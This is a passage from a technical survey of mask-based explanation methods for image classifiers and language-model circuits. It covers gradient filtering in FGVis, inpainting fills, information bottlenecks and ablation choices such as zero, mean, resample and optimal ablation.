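Clipping the activations keeps them within the bounds, but it changes the network that the researcher wants to explain. A masked image that scores 0.9 in the clipped network might score only 0.2 in the original. Wagner and colleagues therefore reject clipping and keep only its effect on the gradient.

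Between the bounds, the clipping function returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1. Outside them, its result is constant, so its slope is 0. By the chain rule, a gradient $\bar\gamma$ that arrives from the layers above leaves the clipping layer as

$$\gamma = \bar\gamma\cdot[h(e)\le b_u]\cdot[h(e)\ge b_l],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. FGVis applies this formula in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone. It first runs the original image through the network and stores all activations. At every step of the search, it runs the masked image through the unmodified network, compares each activation with the stored one, and sets the gradient to zero wherever a unit is outside its bounds. With ReLU units only the upper bound matters, because their values never fall below zero.

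Since the forward pass stays the same, anyone can feed the finished explanation to the original network and check its score. However, the filter doesn't guarantee that units stay within their bounds. It acts only after a unit has crossed its bound, and it then blocks the gradient in both directions, so the class score's gradient can't bring the unit back through that route. A unit can also cross its bound as a side effect of updates driven by other units or by the size penalty, whose gradient bypasses the filter. A unit outside its bound still influences the output. Wagner and colleagues don't report how many units end up outside their bounds.

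A mask that respects every bound can still raise a class score by switching off only the units that count against the class. The linear model with 10,000 pixels has no hidden units for the filter to act on, so the filter can't stop a mask that dims only the pixels that lower the score.

### The filter on the five-unit network

FGVis masks pixels, but the same filter works for gates. In the five-unit network, closing the three $b$ gates activates unit $c$, which is inactive on the original input. Both bounds for $c$ are 0, so clipping would hold it at 0 and block the false route.

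With the filter, $a$ and $c$ alone still give an output of 3, but the optimiser no longer has a gradient that leads to that solution. If the filter compares each gated value with its bounds, the gates on $a$ and $c$ receive only the gradient of the size penalty, which closes them. The $b$ gates open because the output is too low. About 9% of random starts ended on the false route without the filter, but all of them end on the true route with the filter and a small penalty. A search that tried every combination of gates would still return $a$ and $c$, because it uses no gradient.

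### The absent-class test

To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues tried to explain classes that weren't in the picture. They used 1,000 random ImageNet validation images that the network had classified with at least 99.5% confidence. The target was the class the network considered least likely, or the second least likely if the network predicted the first for the plain grey fill. They ran the generation game, which starts from the grey fill, and removed the size penalty to make false evidence easier to create. Without a defence, this procedure closely resembles a known adversarial attack that also aims for the least likely class.

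If the target class is absent from an image, a correct explanation should be empty. For the photograph of the agama lizard, the search without the filter produced artificial structures that VGG16 classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1, while the search with the filter left the image grey. Wagner and colleagues repeated the test on a black image, using 998 target classes. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the target class.

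| Network | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The two failures on photographs had low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues assume that those pictures contained some evidence for the target class.

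This is strong evidence that the filter stops an optimiser from inventing an unrelated class. But a filter that blocked every gradient would also score 0%, so the method must also be shown to find evidence that is present, as FGVis did when it produced a recognisable lizard for "agama". The test also targets the least likely class, which shares few features with the photograph. It doesn't cover similar classes, such as two dog breeds, where a mask could turn one into the other by reusing most of the active units within their bounds.

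### Which part of the rule does the work

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, repeated the black-image test with their own optimiser, which learns nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. With the FGVis rule, the optimiser produced the target class in 0.1% of attempts on each of the same four networks, compared with 92.8% to 97.9% without a filter.

They also tested their own filters, called ClipGrad. One variant blocks a gradient only if it would raise a unit that was inactive on the original image. This variant reduced the rate to between 0% and 0.4%, so on black images, most of the protection seems to come from keeping those units inactive, and limiting how strongly active units can fire seems to add little.

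ClipGrad's strictest variant, value matching, blocks any gradient that would move a unit further from its original value. Unlike FGVis, it lets a unit return after overshooting that value. With value matching, the rate was at most 0.1% on the four networks. It fell from 99.5% to 0.1% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and from 100% to 0.1% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. This kind of protection can therefore work beyond the older networks that Wagner and colleagues tested. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied FGVis to transformer-based networks, but also added noise to the input and clamped the mask values, so its pictures don't isolate the effect of the filter.

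Zhang and McMillan then measured whether the masks still relied on the units behind the original prediction. For each image, they switched off channels near the end of the network until the class probability fell by half. With these channels still off, they returned pixels to a blank image in the order of the mask and calculated how much of the average class probability remained. Without a filter, 79% remained on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, so the masks worked largely through other channels. With value matching, 36% and 42% remained, similar to the results for established methods such as Grad-CAM.

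This measure isn't enough on its own. On VGG16, 42% of another ClipGrad variant's score remained, which looks normal, but the variant produced the target class from a black image in 95.2% of attempts. Zhang and McMillan compared FGVis only on black images, so we don't know how much of its score would remain.

### Deletion scores with a grey fill

Wagner and colleagues also report deletion scores. They replaced pixels with grey in the mask's ranking order and averaged the class probability over the replacement steps, so a lower score is better. FGVis scored 0.064 on both ResNet50 and VGG16. The next best method, RISE, scored 0.108 on ResNet50 and 0.098 on VGG16, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.109.

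These scores are weak support because the FGVis search had already minimised the class probability with the same grey fill. The holes can also confuse a network. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) replaced square patches with grey until none of the picture was left. ResNet-50's average accuracy was 37% when they removed the most important patches first, but only 24% when they removed patches at random. They explain that scattered patches resemble a maze or crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes. With their own masking technique, the order reversed, and average accuracy was 48% when they removed the most important patches first and 58% when they removed patches at random.

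*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also found that convolutional networks seem to rely on the masking pattern instead of the remaining pixels. FGVis highlights thin lines and single pixels, so its low deletion scores may come partly from the pattern that deleting them creates.

### Features that an object suppresses

A unit that is inactive on the original picture may correctly become active when part of the picture is removed. Suppose a unit for "empty road" computes $\text{ReLU}(2-3d)$, where $d$ is 1 if the picture contains a car and 0 if it doesn't. On a photograph of a car, the unit outputs 0. If the mask removes the car cleanly, the output rises to 2, which is the correct response to an empty road, but FGVis treats this as a violation.

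The harm depends on what the researcher asks. If the question is why the network predicted "car", the search can still lower the units that support "car". If the question is what kept the network from predicting "empty road", the answer is the car, but the filter discards the gradient through the unit that would reveal it. The counts of newly active units in pruned networks have the same weakness, since they treat every one as a fault. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge a related limit of their measures. Restoring pixels step by step always changes the hidden activations, and the measures have no threshold for when such a change alters what an explanation means.

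### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Changing the gradient can also produce maps that reflect the picture more than the network. Wagner and colleagues note that most of the pixels FGVis highlights form the edges of the object, and an edge detector with no knowledge of the classes could draw a similar map. A parameter-randomisation test checks for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map barely changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a variant of guided backpropagation, a method that alters the gradient at each ReLU, failed this test on one object detector.

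There appears to be no published parameter-randomisation test of FGVis. Zhang and McMillan ran one on their own filtered maps and report that the maps depend on the learned weights. This is encouraging for FGVis, but FGVis uses a different filtering rule.

The results of such a test would also need careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomising a network's top layers changes some activation statistics only slightly, so explanations with little noise should stay partly similar to the originals. In FGVis, the stored activations below the randomised layers would stay exactly the same, and so would their bounds.

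Wagner and colleagues offer indirect evidence from colour. Their explanations for VGG16 consistently kept the yellow of school buses but often lost the colour of minivans. When they swapped the colour channels of the photographs the network had classified correctly, it still recognised 83% of the 21 minivans but only 8% of the 42 school buses. The explanations therefore matched a difference in how the network treats the two classes, which a plain edge detector could not have revealed. This test covered only two classes, so it doesn't replace a randomisation test.

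### Switching off the hidden region inside the network

FGVis still gives the network an image with the missing pixels replaced by grey. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) propose leaving out the fill and switching off the parts of the network that correspond to the hidden region. Their implementation for convolutional networks, ConvAD, needs no further training.

ConvAD passes the mask through the network along with the image. After each convolution, it calculates what share of the inputs to each output value was visible. For example, if three of the nine inputs to a 3 by 3 filter were visible, the share is one third. ConvAD keeps outputs whose share is above a threshold $\tau$ and sets the others to zero. The pattern of kept and zeroed outputs becomes the mask for the next layer. ConvAD applies this mask before every further convolution, and before and after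 any operation that changes the size of the grid. The repetition is necessary because a later layer may add a constant that turns a zero back into a signal.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that with an all-visible mask, the modified network $\mathcal N'$ gives the same output as the original network $\mathcal N$ on every image:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\mathcal N'(x,\mathbf 1).$$

If every input is visible, every share is 1, so ConvAD multiplies all activations by 1 at each step and changes nothing. According to the ConvAD paper, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking lacks this guarantee. The theorem covers only the case where nothing is hidden, so it doesn't show that the activations are natural once part of the image is hidden.

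Chanchal and colleagues used 150 images from each of three datasets and three convolutional networks. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that kept the class, using a search called ReX and the rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. They then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the class. On average, ConvAD's explanations were 30% to 40% more robust than those from other masking methods, and they transferred up to 22% better to other networks. In one example, several fills gave pixel sets that EfficientNet-V2 classified as "platypus", but only ConvAD's set contained any of the animal. On photographs of other classes, ConvAD's explanations were only about 20% robust at the strictest confidence setting.

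This advantage may be partly due to the size of ConvAD's explanations. For RegNetY on ImageNet, also at the strictest setting, they covered 15.9% of the picture, compared with 6.3% to 10.2% for four constant fills. A larger piece of an object is likely to be classified the same way on more backgrounds. Chanchal and colleagues dismiss the high transferability of one layer-masking variant because its explanations were so large, and the same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to ConvAD.

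ConvAD also doesn't prevent inactive units from turning on. If the $b$ units in the five-unit network are in the hidden region and $a$ is in the visible one, ConvAD sets the $b$ units to zero. Unit $c$ has one visible input, so it stays on with a value of 2, and the false route again gives an output of 3. Balasubramanian and Feizi observed a related effect in ResNet-50, where filling the hidden part of each layer with zeros created strong activations along its edge. Their layer masking avoids this by padding the edge with averages of the neighbouring values.

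Chanchal and colleagues name leakage as a limitation of ConvAD. At the edge of a mask, a filter covers both hidden and visible values, and the method can't separate their effects. The researchers used a threshold of 0, which switches off an output only if all its inputs are hidden. With 3 by 3 filters that move one step at a time, a hidden region 10 pixels wide then shrinks by 2 pixels per layer and is gone after five layers.

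Scattered masks leak far more. In the published algorithm, the first convolution reads the original image, including the hidden pixels. If a mask hides every second pixel in a chessboard pattern, every 3-by-3 window still contains a visible pixel. At a threshold of 0, no activations are switched off, so the network receives the whole image.

The method also requires access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues didn't test it with masks learned by gradient descent. Its threshold provides no useful gradient, so an optimiser would need a smooth version. If that version leaked in the same way, the optimiser could use a chessboard mask to halve the size penalty while the network still used the hidden pixels.

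## Does a more natural fill solve the problem?

The remedies so far restrict the mask or the network's response to it. Another approach changes the fill so that the masked image looks like a real photograph. Natural fills prevent many of the odd responses that grey patches and noise cause. However, the most natural fills come from a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic images, and this model can put back the evidence that the mask removed.

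### What a fill leaves behind and what it adds

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out each bird along its outline, filled the hole and gave the result to the classifier Inception-v3. One fill came from DeepFill, an inpainting network, which completes the missing part of a picture from its surroundings.

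| Fill in place of the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves the most information in the image because it removes fine detail but keeps colours and rough shapes. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32.

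Grey and noise fills hide the bird's colours but leave its outline visible. Accuracy is lowest with the noise fill, but that doesn't make it the cleanest, because accuracy also falls when a fill adds evidence for another class. Even a perfect fill should leave accuracy above zero, since a lake or a branch in the background can still be evidence of the species.

A patch from another photograph has natural texture, but its contents can affect the model's scores. A dog's ear, for example, may raise the score for "dog". The patch also tends to leave a hard edge where it meets the rest of the picture. Averaging the scores over many patches evens out the effects of their contents, but every filled copy of the picture still has an edge in the same place.

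### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* introduced the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how a method represents missing pixels. The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers replaced patches with black for ResNet-50. For comparison, they used ViT-S, a vision transformer that let them drop patches without any fill.

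When half the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches, which usually show background, were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little to do with the original class.

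Other colours did not help. The average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour at each pixel all gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias without removing it. Of these simple fills, blur adds the least evidence but also leaves the most of the original evidence, since people could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph.

The researchers also ran Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game on ResNet-50, with one mask value per patch and a black fill. They then blacked out patches in the masks' order of importance and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The learned ranking did no better than a random one. The masks may still have been right, because the test also used black patches. If blacking out random patches already changes most predictions, even a good ranking can't do much better.

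Dropping patches avoids the need for a fill, but a transformer can only keep or drop a whole patch, so it cannot apply a mask value of 0.4. The researchers therefore did not optimise masks on the transformer. REINFORCE could optimise these keep-or-drop masks, but its gradients would be noisier.

### Learning which pixels to drop while a generator fills them in

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from the prediction the classifier would make if it had not seen a region. Write $x_K$ for the kept pixels and $x_R$ for the removed ones. The ideal answer averages the score over everything that could plausibly have been in the region:

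$$f_c(x_K) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R\sim p(x_R\mid x_K)}\big[f_c(x_K, x_R)\big].$$

Nobody knows the true distribution $p$, so a generative model $G$ supplies the samples.

An inpainter has to know exactly which pixels are missing, so it can't work with a mask that half removes a pixel. The method, FIDO, therefore learns a probability $\theta_u$ of keeping each pixel. In every step it draws a batch of all-or-nothing masks, the generator completes each image, and the classifier scores the results. In the notation used so far, the preservation game becomes

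$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\text{Bern}(\theta)}\Big[\lambda\sum_u m_u - s_c\big(m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot\hat x\big)\Big],\qquad \hat x\sim p_G(\hat x\mid x_K),$$

where $\text{Bern}(\theta)$ keeps each pixel independently with its own probability and $s_c$ is the log-odds of the class, $\log f_c-\log(1-f_c)$. The gradient comes from a smooth relaxation related to the hard concrete gate. All probabilities start at 0.5, and the search takes 300 steps, or about a minute per image. The finished $\theta$ serves as the explanation.

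As in RISE, random draws rarely produce a pattern that depends on thousands of exact mask values. This protection weakens as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a ResNet as the classifier. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the map misses the labelled object. The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, crops the original photograph to such a box, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

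$$\log\max(a,\,0.05)-\log f_c(\text{crop}).$$

Here $a$ is the crop's share of the picture. A low value means that a small crop is enough for a confident prediction.

| Fill used in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
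| DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator, DeepFill, has the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. A fixed box in the centre of every picture had an error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues explain that people draw boxes around whole objects, while FIDO marks a few informative parts. The saliency metric supports this explanation, and the evidence is fairly independent because the crop comes from the original photograph and contains no generated pixels. The metric does not establish that the network relied on those parts when given the full picture.

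They also separated the effect of the generator from that of the random masks, using 1,000 images. Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask with blur scored 1.097 on the saliency metric. Random masks scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with DeepFill. A continuous mask with DeepFill needs a threshold to decide which pixels count as missing. Its score ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, so adding a generator to an existing search can make the result worse.

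Even with DeepFill, some small artifacts remained outside the objects, so FIDO learns a coarse grid of 56 by 56 values and adds a small roughness penalty. All the methods that Chang and colleagues compared were prone to artifacts when the size penalty was low.

### Adding an inpainter to existing methods

The two groups disagree about which game suits a generator. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because they saw more artifacts in the deletion game, where raising any of 999 other classes is enough to succeed. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because DeepFill had learned to fill holes from the surrounding scene, not to generate a scene around an object. When they kept only the bird in each of 50 photographs, DeepFill added feathers and beaks to the background.

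Both concerns seem justified. The pasted feathers matter particularly for preservation masks, because they can support the class even though they weren't in the photograph, and their effect is then attributed to the mask. With deletion, the completed images look better, but the optimiser's task is still as easy as an adversarial attack's.

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the fill in three methods and tested each on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. One method slides a grey square across the image. Another, LIME, masks random segments of the image and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which segments remain. The third is a revised version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask. The deletion score is similar to the one used for FGVis, and lower is better in every column.

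| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Optimised mask, revised | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Agarwal and Nguyen revised the search because the inpainter brought no gain in early tests with the original one. They attribute this to the original search's instability and to its penalties on mask size and roughness, which bias the mask regardless of the fill. They dropped both penalties and the jitter. Their search starts with nothing removed, removes the two mask pixels with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance.

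With blur as the fill, the new search alone lowered the localisation error from 29.35% to 24.4%. Replacing blur with the inpainter lowered it by another 0.37 percentage points, or about seven images out of 2,000. So for optimised masks, nearly all of the gain in localisation came from the new search rather than the more natural fill. The deletion score improved more clearly. In Agarwal and Nguyen's results, LIME with the inpainter had a lower (better) deletion score than their optimised mask with the inpainter on both datasets, although they write that the optimised mask did best on this test.

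The case for a natural fill is stronger with random masks. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of LIME's grey-filled copies to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With the inpainter, its predictions were spread almost evenly. A grey square completely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square, so some of the change measured with a grey square comes from the square itself rather than from what it covers.

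The inpainter made the maps more stable in most comparisons but not all. When the resolution of the optimised mask changed, the rank correlation between the maps was 0.52 with blur and 0.70 with the inpainter. For the sliding square, the rank correlation across different square sizes fell from 0.40 to 0.32 with the inpainter.

### When the inpainter rebuilds the object

Better inpainters can make a different error more likely, which is restoring the object they were meant to remove. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) combined LIME with LaMa, a newer inpainter. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed a few pixels along their borders. LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in, so the "removed" image closely resembled the original. An importance score based on that image would make the rose hips appear to hardly matter.

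Their remedy is to widen the mask by a few pixels on all sides before inpainting. With the wider mask, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background. In other examples, the class probability stayed high without widening and dropped sharply with 8 extra pixels.

The best width is hard to choose. On 100 ImageNet images, the average saliency metric was −1.766 without widening, −1.816 with 3 pixels and −1.692 with 8 pixels. Plain LIME scored −1.625. These values use the best threshold for each image, so they aren't comparable with those for FIDO. The gain from 3 pixels is small compared with the variation between images (median deviation about 0.54). For DeepFill, 8 pixels worked best. Too wide a mask also removes parts of neighbouring segments, so their importance mixes with the target's.

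Lindl and colleagues measured naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on real and altered images. A lower score means the altered images are closer to real photographs. On LIME's scattered masks, LaMa scored 6.7, and filling each segment with its average colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, an older generator, scored 56.5, which is worse than the plain colour.

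However, a low distance isn't enough to make a fill suitable for explanations. An inpainter that perfectly restored every removed object would reach a distance of zero, because it would reproduce the original images, with nothing removed. The same objection applies to a test by Chang and colleagues, who removed random pixels and preferred fills that kept the class probability high.

LIME draws its masks at random, so the inpainter restored the rose hips by accident. An optimiser could find masks that make this happen systematically. Suppose an object fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels. In the preservation game, keeping the whole object adds 2,500 units of size penalty, while keeping only a rim one pixel wide adds 196. If the inpainter can rebuild the object from its rim, the mask gets nearly the same score with 8% of the penalty, and the explanation is just an outline. Widening the removed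 area would erase such a thin rim. The problem largely corrects itself in the deletion game, because a mask fails to lower the score if it leaves a rim from which the inpainter can rebuild the object.

Explanations with LaMa were also slightly less stable than those with a plain colour. Over ten runs, the agreement between rankings of the top segments averaged 0.889 with the plain colour, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill, where 1 means identical rankings. Lindl and colleagues suspect that stability drops because the content of an inpainted segment depends on which other segments are missing.

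### Matched noise inside the network

A method can also remove information after the image has entered the network, where the fill is a set of activations. (Researchers who mask language-model components face a similar choice of ablation value.) Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert an information bottleneck, which replaces part of a layer's activations $R$ with noise:

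$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2).$$

Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which acts as a gate. The noise has the same mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ as that activation has across many images. The search minimises the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the information that passes through. For an activation with the value $r$, this information is

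$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\Big[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2\tfrac{(r-\mu_R)^2}{\sigma_R^2}\Big]-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero when $\lambda=0$. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. At $\lambda=0.5$, an average activation costs 0.46 bits, and one that lies two standard deviations from the mean costs 1.18 bits.

The search starts with $\lambda\approx0.993$ everywhere and takes ten steps, each on ten copies with different noise. The masks need smoothing even though the noise changes. Without smoothing, they formed a grid because later layers skip some positions of the feature map.

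On ResNet-50, 62% of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside the object's box, compared with 46.8% for the best earlier method. In a test that removes image tiles, the score was 0.573, no gain over that method's 0.577. On both measures, predicting $\lambda$ with a shared network did worse than optimising it separately.

Matching the mean and variance doesn't make the altered activations natural, for several reasons.

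- **Blending shrinks the variance.** For a fixed $\lambda=0.5$, the variance of $Z$ is $0.25\sigma_R^2+0.25\sigma_R^2$, half the natural value. Schulz and colleagues also point out that $\lambda$ depends on the image, so in general neither the mean nor the variance of $Z$ matches.
- **The shape of the distribution can differ.** Suppose a ReLU unit is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. Normal noise with these values is negative in about 37% of draws, although the unit never is.
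- **The noise ignores relations between units.** If two units always have equal values with a variance of 1, their difference is always 0. With independent noise, the difference has a variance of 2, and a later unit that detects differences becomes active.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that activations are generally not independent, and prove that their formula then overestimates the information, so if the estimate is zero for a region, the network can predict the class without it. They add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. The proof concerns information, so it doesn't rule out hidden pathways that the unnatural activations open.

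Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a fill that comes closer to natural activations. They take two versions of an image, one with a visual cue and one without it, and run both through the network. At layer $l$, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. They measure how much of the cue's effect on the class score this undoes:

$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

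Here $z_c(x)$ is the score with the cue, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score without it, and $z_c^{(l)}$ is the score after the replacement. If these are 10, 4 and 5, the replacement undoes five sixths of the cue's effect.

They report that the replacement undoes most of the effect in early layers but little of it beyond some depth. By that depth, the cue has already influenced activations elsewhere, so a region of a deep feature map can be unnecessary even though the same region of the image was decisive. The replacement also mixes activations from two images, so the combination can still be out-of-distribution.

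### Graphs and time series

Masks over other kinds of data have the same problem. In a molecular graph, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(3-n)$ for one type of atom, where $n$ is the atom's number of bonds, and every atom of that type in the training data has four. The unit then always outputs 0 on that data. If a mask keeps only one of the four bonds, the unit outputs 2, a value that no molecule in the training data produced. A learned mask may also set bonds to 0.5, which has no chemical meaning.

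One remedy is to replace removed messages with learned vectors, as GraphMask does, which keeps the number of messages the same. Another is to fill in the removed part of the graph with something plausible, as inpainting does for images, so that the network always receives a complete graph. The generator can rebuild a removed group of atoms if its identity can be inferred from the kept atoms.

In a time series, a constant fill creates jumps. If a heart trace stays near 5 and a mask sets 20 readings to 0, a filter that subtracts each reading from the next outputs about −5 at the start of the gap and about +5 at the end. Drawing a straight line across the gap removes the jumps, but a flat stretch where a beat should be can itself indicate a medical problem, just as green pixels can suggest grass. A generator would draw a normal beat there, which avoids falsely suggesting a problem but may restore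 what the mask was meant to remove.

Tritscher and colleagues, cited by Lindl and colleagues, used a generative model to fill in missing values when explaining anomalies in tabular data. They found that the quality of the explanations was stable across several datasets and models.

### An explanation of two models at once

With a generated fill, the score depends on both the classifier and the generator, even if the generator is perfect. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by their heads, and a mask removes the head but keeps the hooves. The generator has learned that such hooves belong to horses, so it paints a horse's head, and the classifier outputs "horse". In the preservation game, the hooves then look sufficient, although the classifier never uses them. In the deletion game, removing the head barely lowers the score, so the head looks unimportant. A plain grey patch over the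 head would have given the right answer for this classifier.

The map alone isn't enough to tell whether the classifier or the generator is responsible for a highlighted region. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted part of the net around the fish. Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses the net as context. The net may also have led the generator to produce content that the classifier associates with a tench.

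Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their method can be only as good as the generator's model of images, and they expect it to ease as generators improve. Better generators should help with pasted feathers and blurred backgrounds, but not with the horse, because they would paint a more convincing head.

An optimiser can also exploit the generator's weaknesses. If gradients pass through the generator, the search can find kept pixels that make it produce unusually strong evidence for the class, much as an adversarial attack finds pixels that mislead a classifier. Blocking those gradients removes one source of artifacts, but the optimiser then treats the fill as fixed. Its gradient omits the mask's effect on the generated content, so it doesn't match the score being optimised.

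## What goes wrong when masks are learned over the parts of a language model?

Researchers who gate the parts of a language model usually want one set of gates that explains a whole task, so the gates have to work on hundreds or thousands of prompts. This protects against the quirks of a single input, as a shared mask predictor does, but not against a replacement value that distorts the computation in later layers in the same way on every prompt.

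A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. A component's input is therefore a sum with one term for every earlier component, and each term counts as a connection. GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,500 connections.

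A circuit is the subset of components or connections said to carry out a task. The most common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

### Gates on weights, nodes and connections

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced subnetwork probing in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They wanted to know whether a trained model already encodes a linguistic property. They put a hard concrete gate $z_j$ on each weight, left the weights $W$ unchanged, and trained the gates on

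$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(z\cdot W)\big]+\lambda\sum_j P(z_j>0).$$

The first term is the error on the task and the second is the expected number of open gates. A closed gate sets its weight to zero.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on connections instead. If $a_j$ is the output of component $j$ and $\tilde a_j$ its replacement, component $i$ receives

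$$h_i=\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,a_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde a_j\big).$$

This is the formula for a masked image, with $\tilde a_j$ as the fill. The fill comes from an altered prompt or an average over prompts. The loss is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and the gated model, which is zero if they are equal. A constraint on the number of open gates keeps the circuit small. Edge Pruning therefore trains the gates to reproduce the model's output, whereas subnetwork probing trains them to solve the task.

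In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then learned gates on nodes, their term for single neurons and channels. A step function keeps every gate fully open or fully closed in the forward pass, and a smooth curve replaces it in the backward pass. The loss is the task error plus a penalty for each open gate.

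One of their circuits uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the matching quotation mark. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. After each search, Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's final scores, and they write that it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

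### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

There are four common ways to replace the output of a part that a gate switches off. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, called the donor. Optimal ablation uses a constant found by gradient descent.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that removing a component raises the loss in two ways. Later layers lose the information that the component carried about the prompt (deletion), and they also process the value they receive instead as if it were genuine, which distorts their output (spoofing). Only the increase from deletion measures how much the model needed the component's information.

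The table gives the average error for three invented components, which illustrate the difference. Each component's value $a$ varies or stays constant as described, but the full model's output is the same on every prompt. Removing a component therefore loses no information about the prompt, so all of the error is spoofing.

| Component and output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
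| $a$ is always 5; the output is $a-5$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ is 4 or 6; the output is its distance from 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and another component $b$ are both 4 or both 6; the output is the distance between them | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing the component's value with zero fails in every row because the component never takes that value. In the second row, the mean is 5, which the component never takes either. Resampling always gives a value the component does take, but in the last row it breaks the match between $a$ and $b$ on half the prompts.

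The optimal constant $a^*$ is the one with the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better, because the loss under a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, and at least one constant must be as good as that average. Li and Janson conclude that any additional loss under such a replacement comes entirely from spoofing, since the constant contains no more information about the prompt than the replacement does. They report that this additional loss is typically very large compared with the loss that remains under the optimal constant.

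In the last row of the table, even the best constant causes an error of 1, because no single value can match $b$ on every prompt. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a constant can, but some of the remaining error may still come from spoofing.

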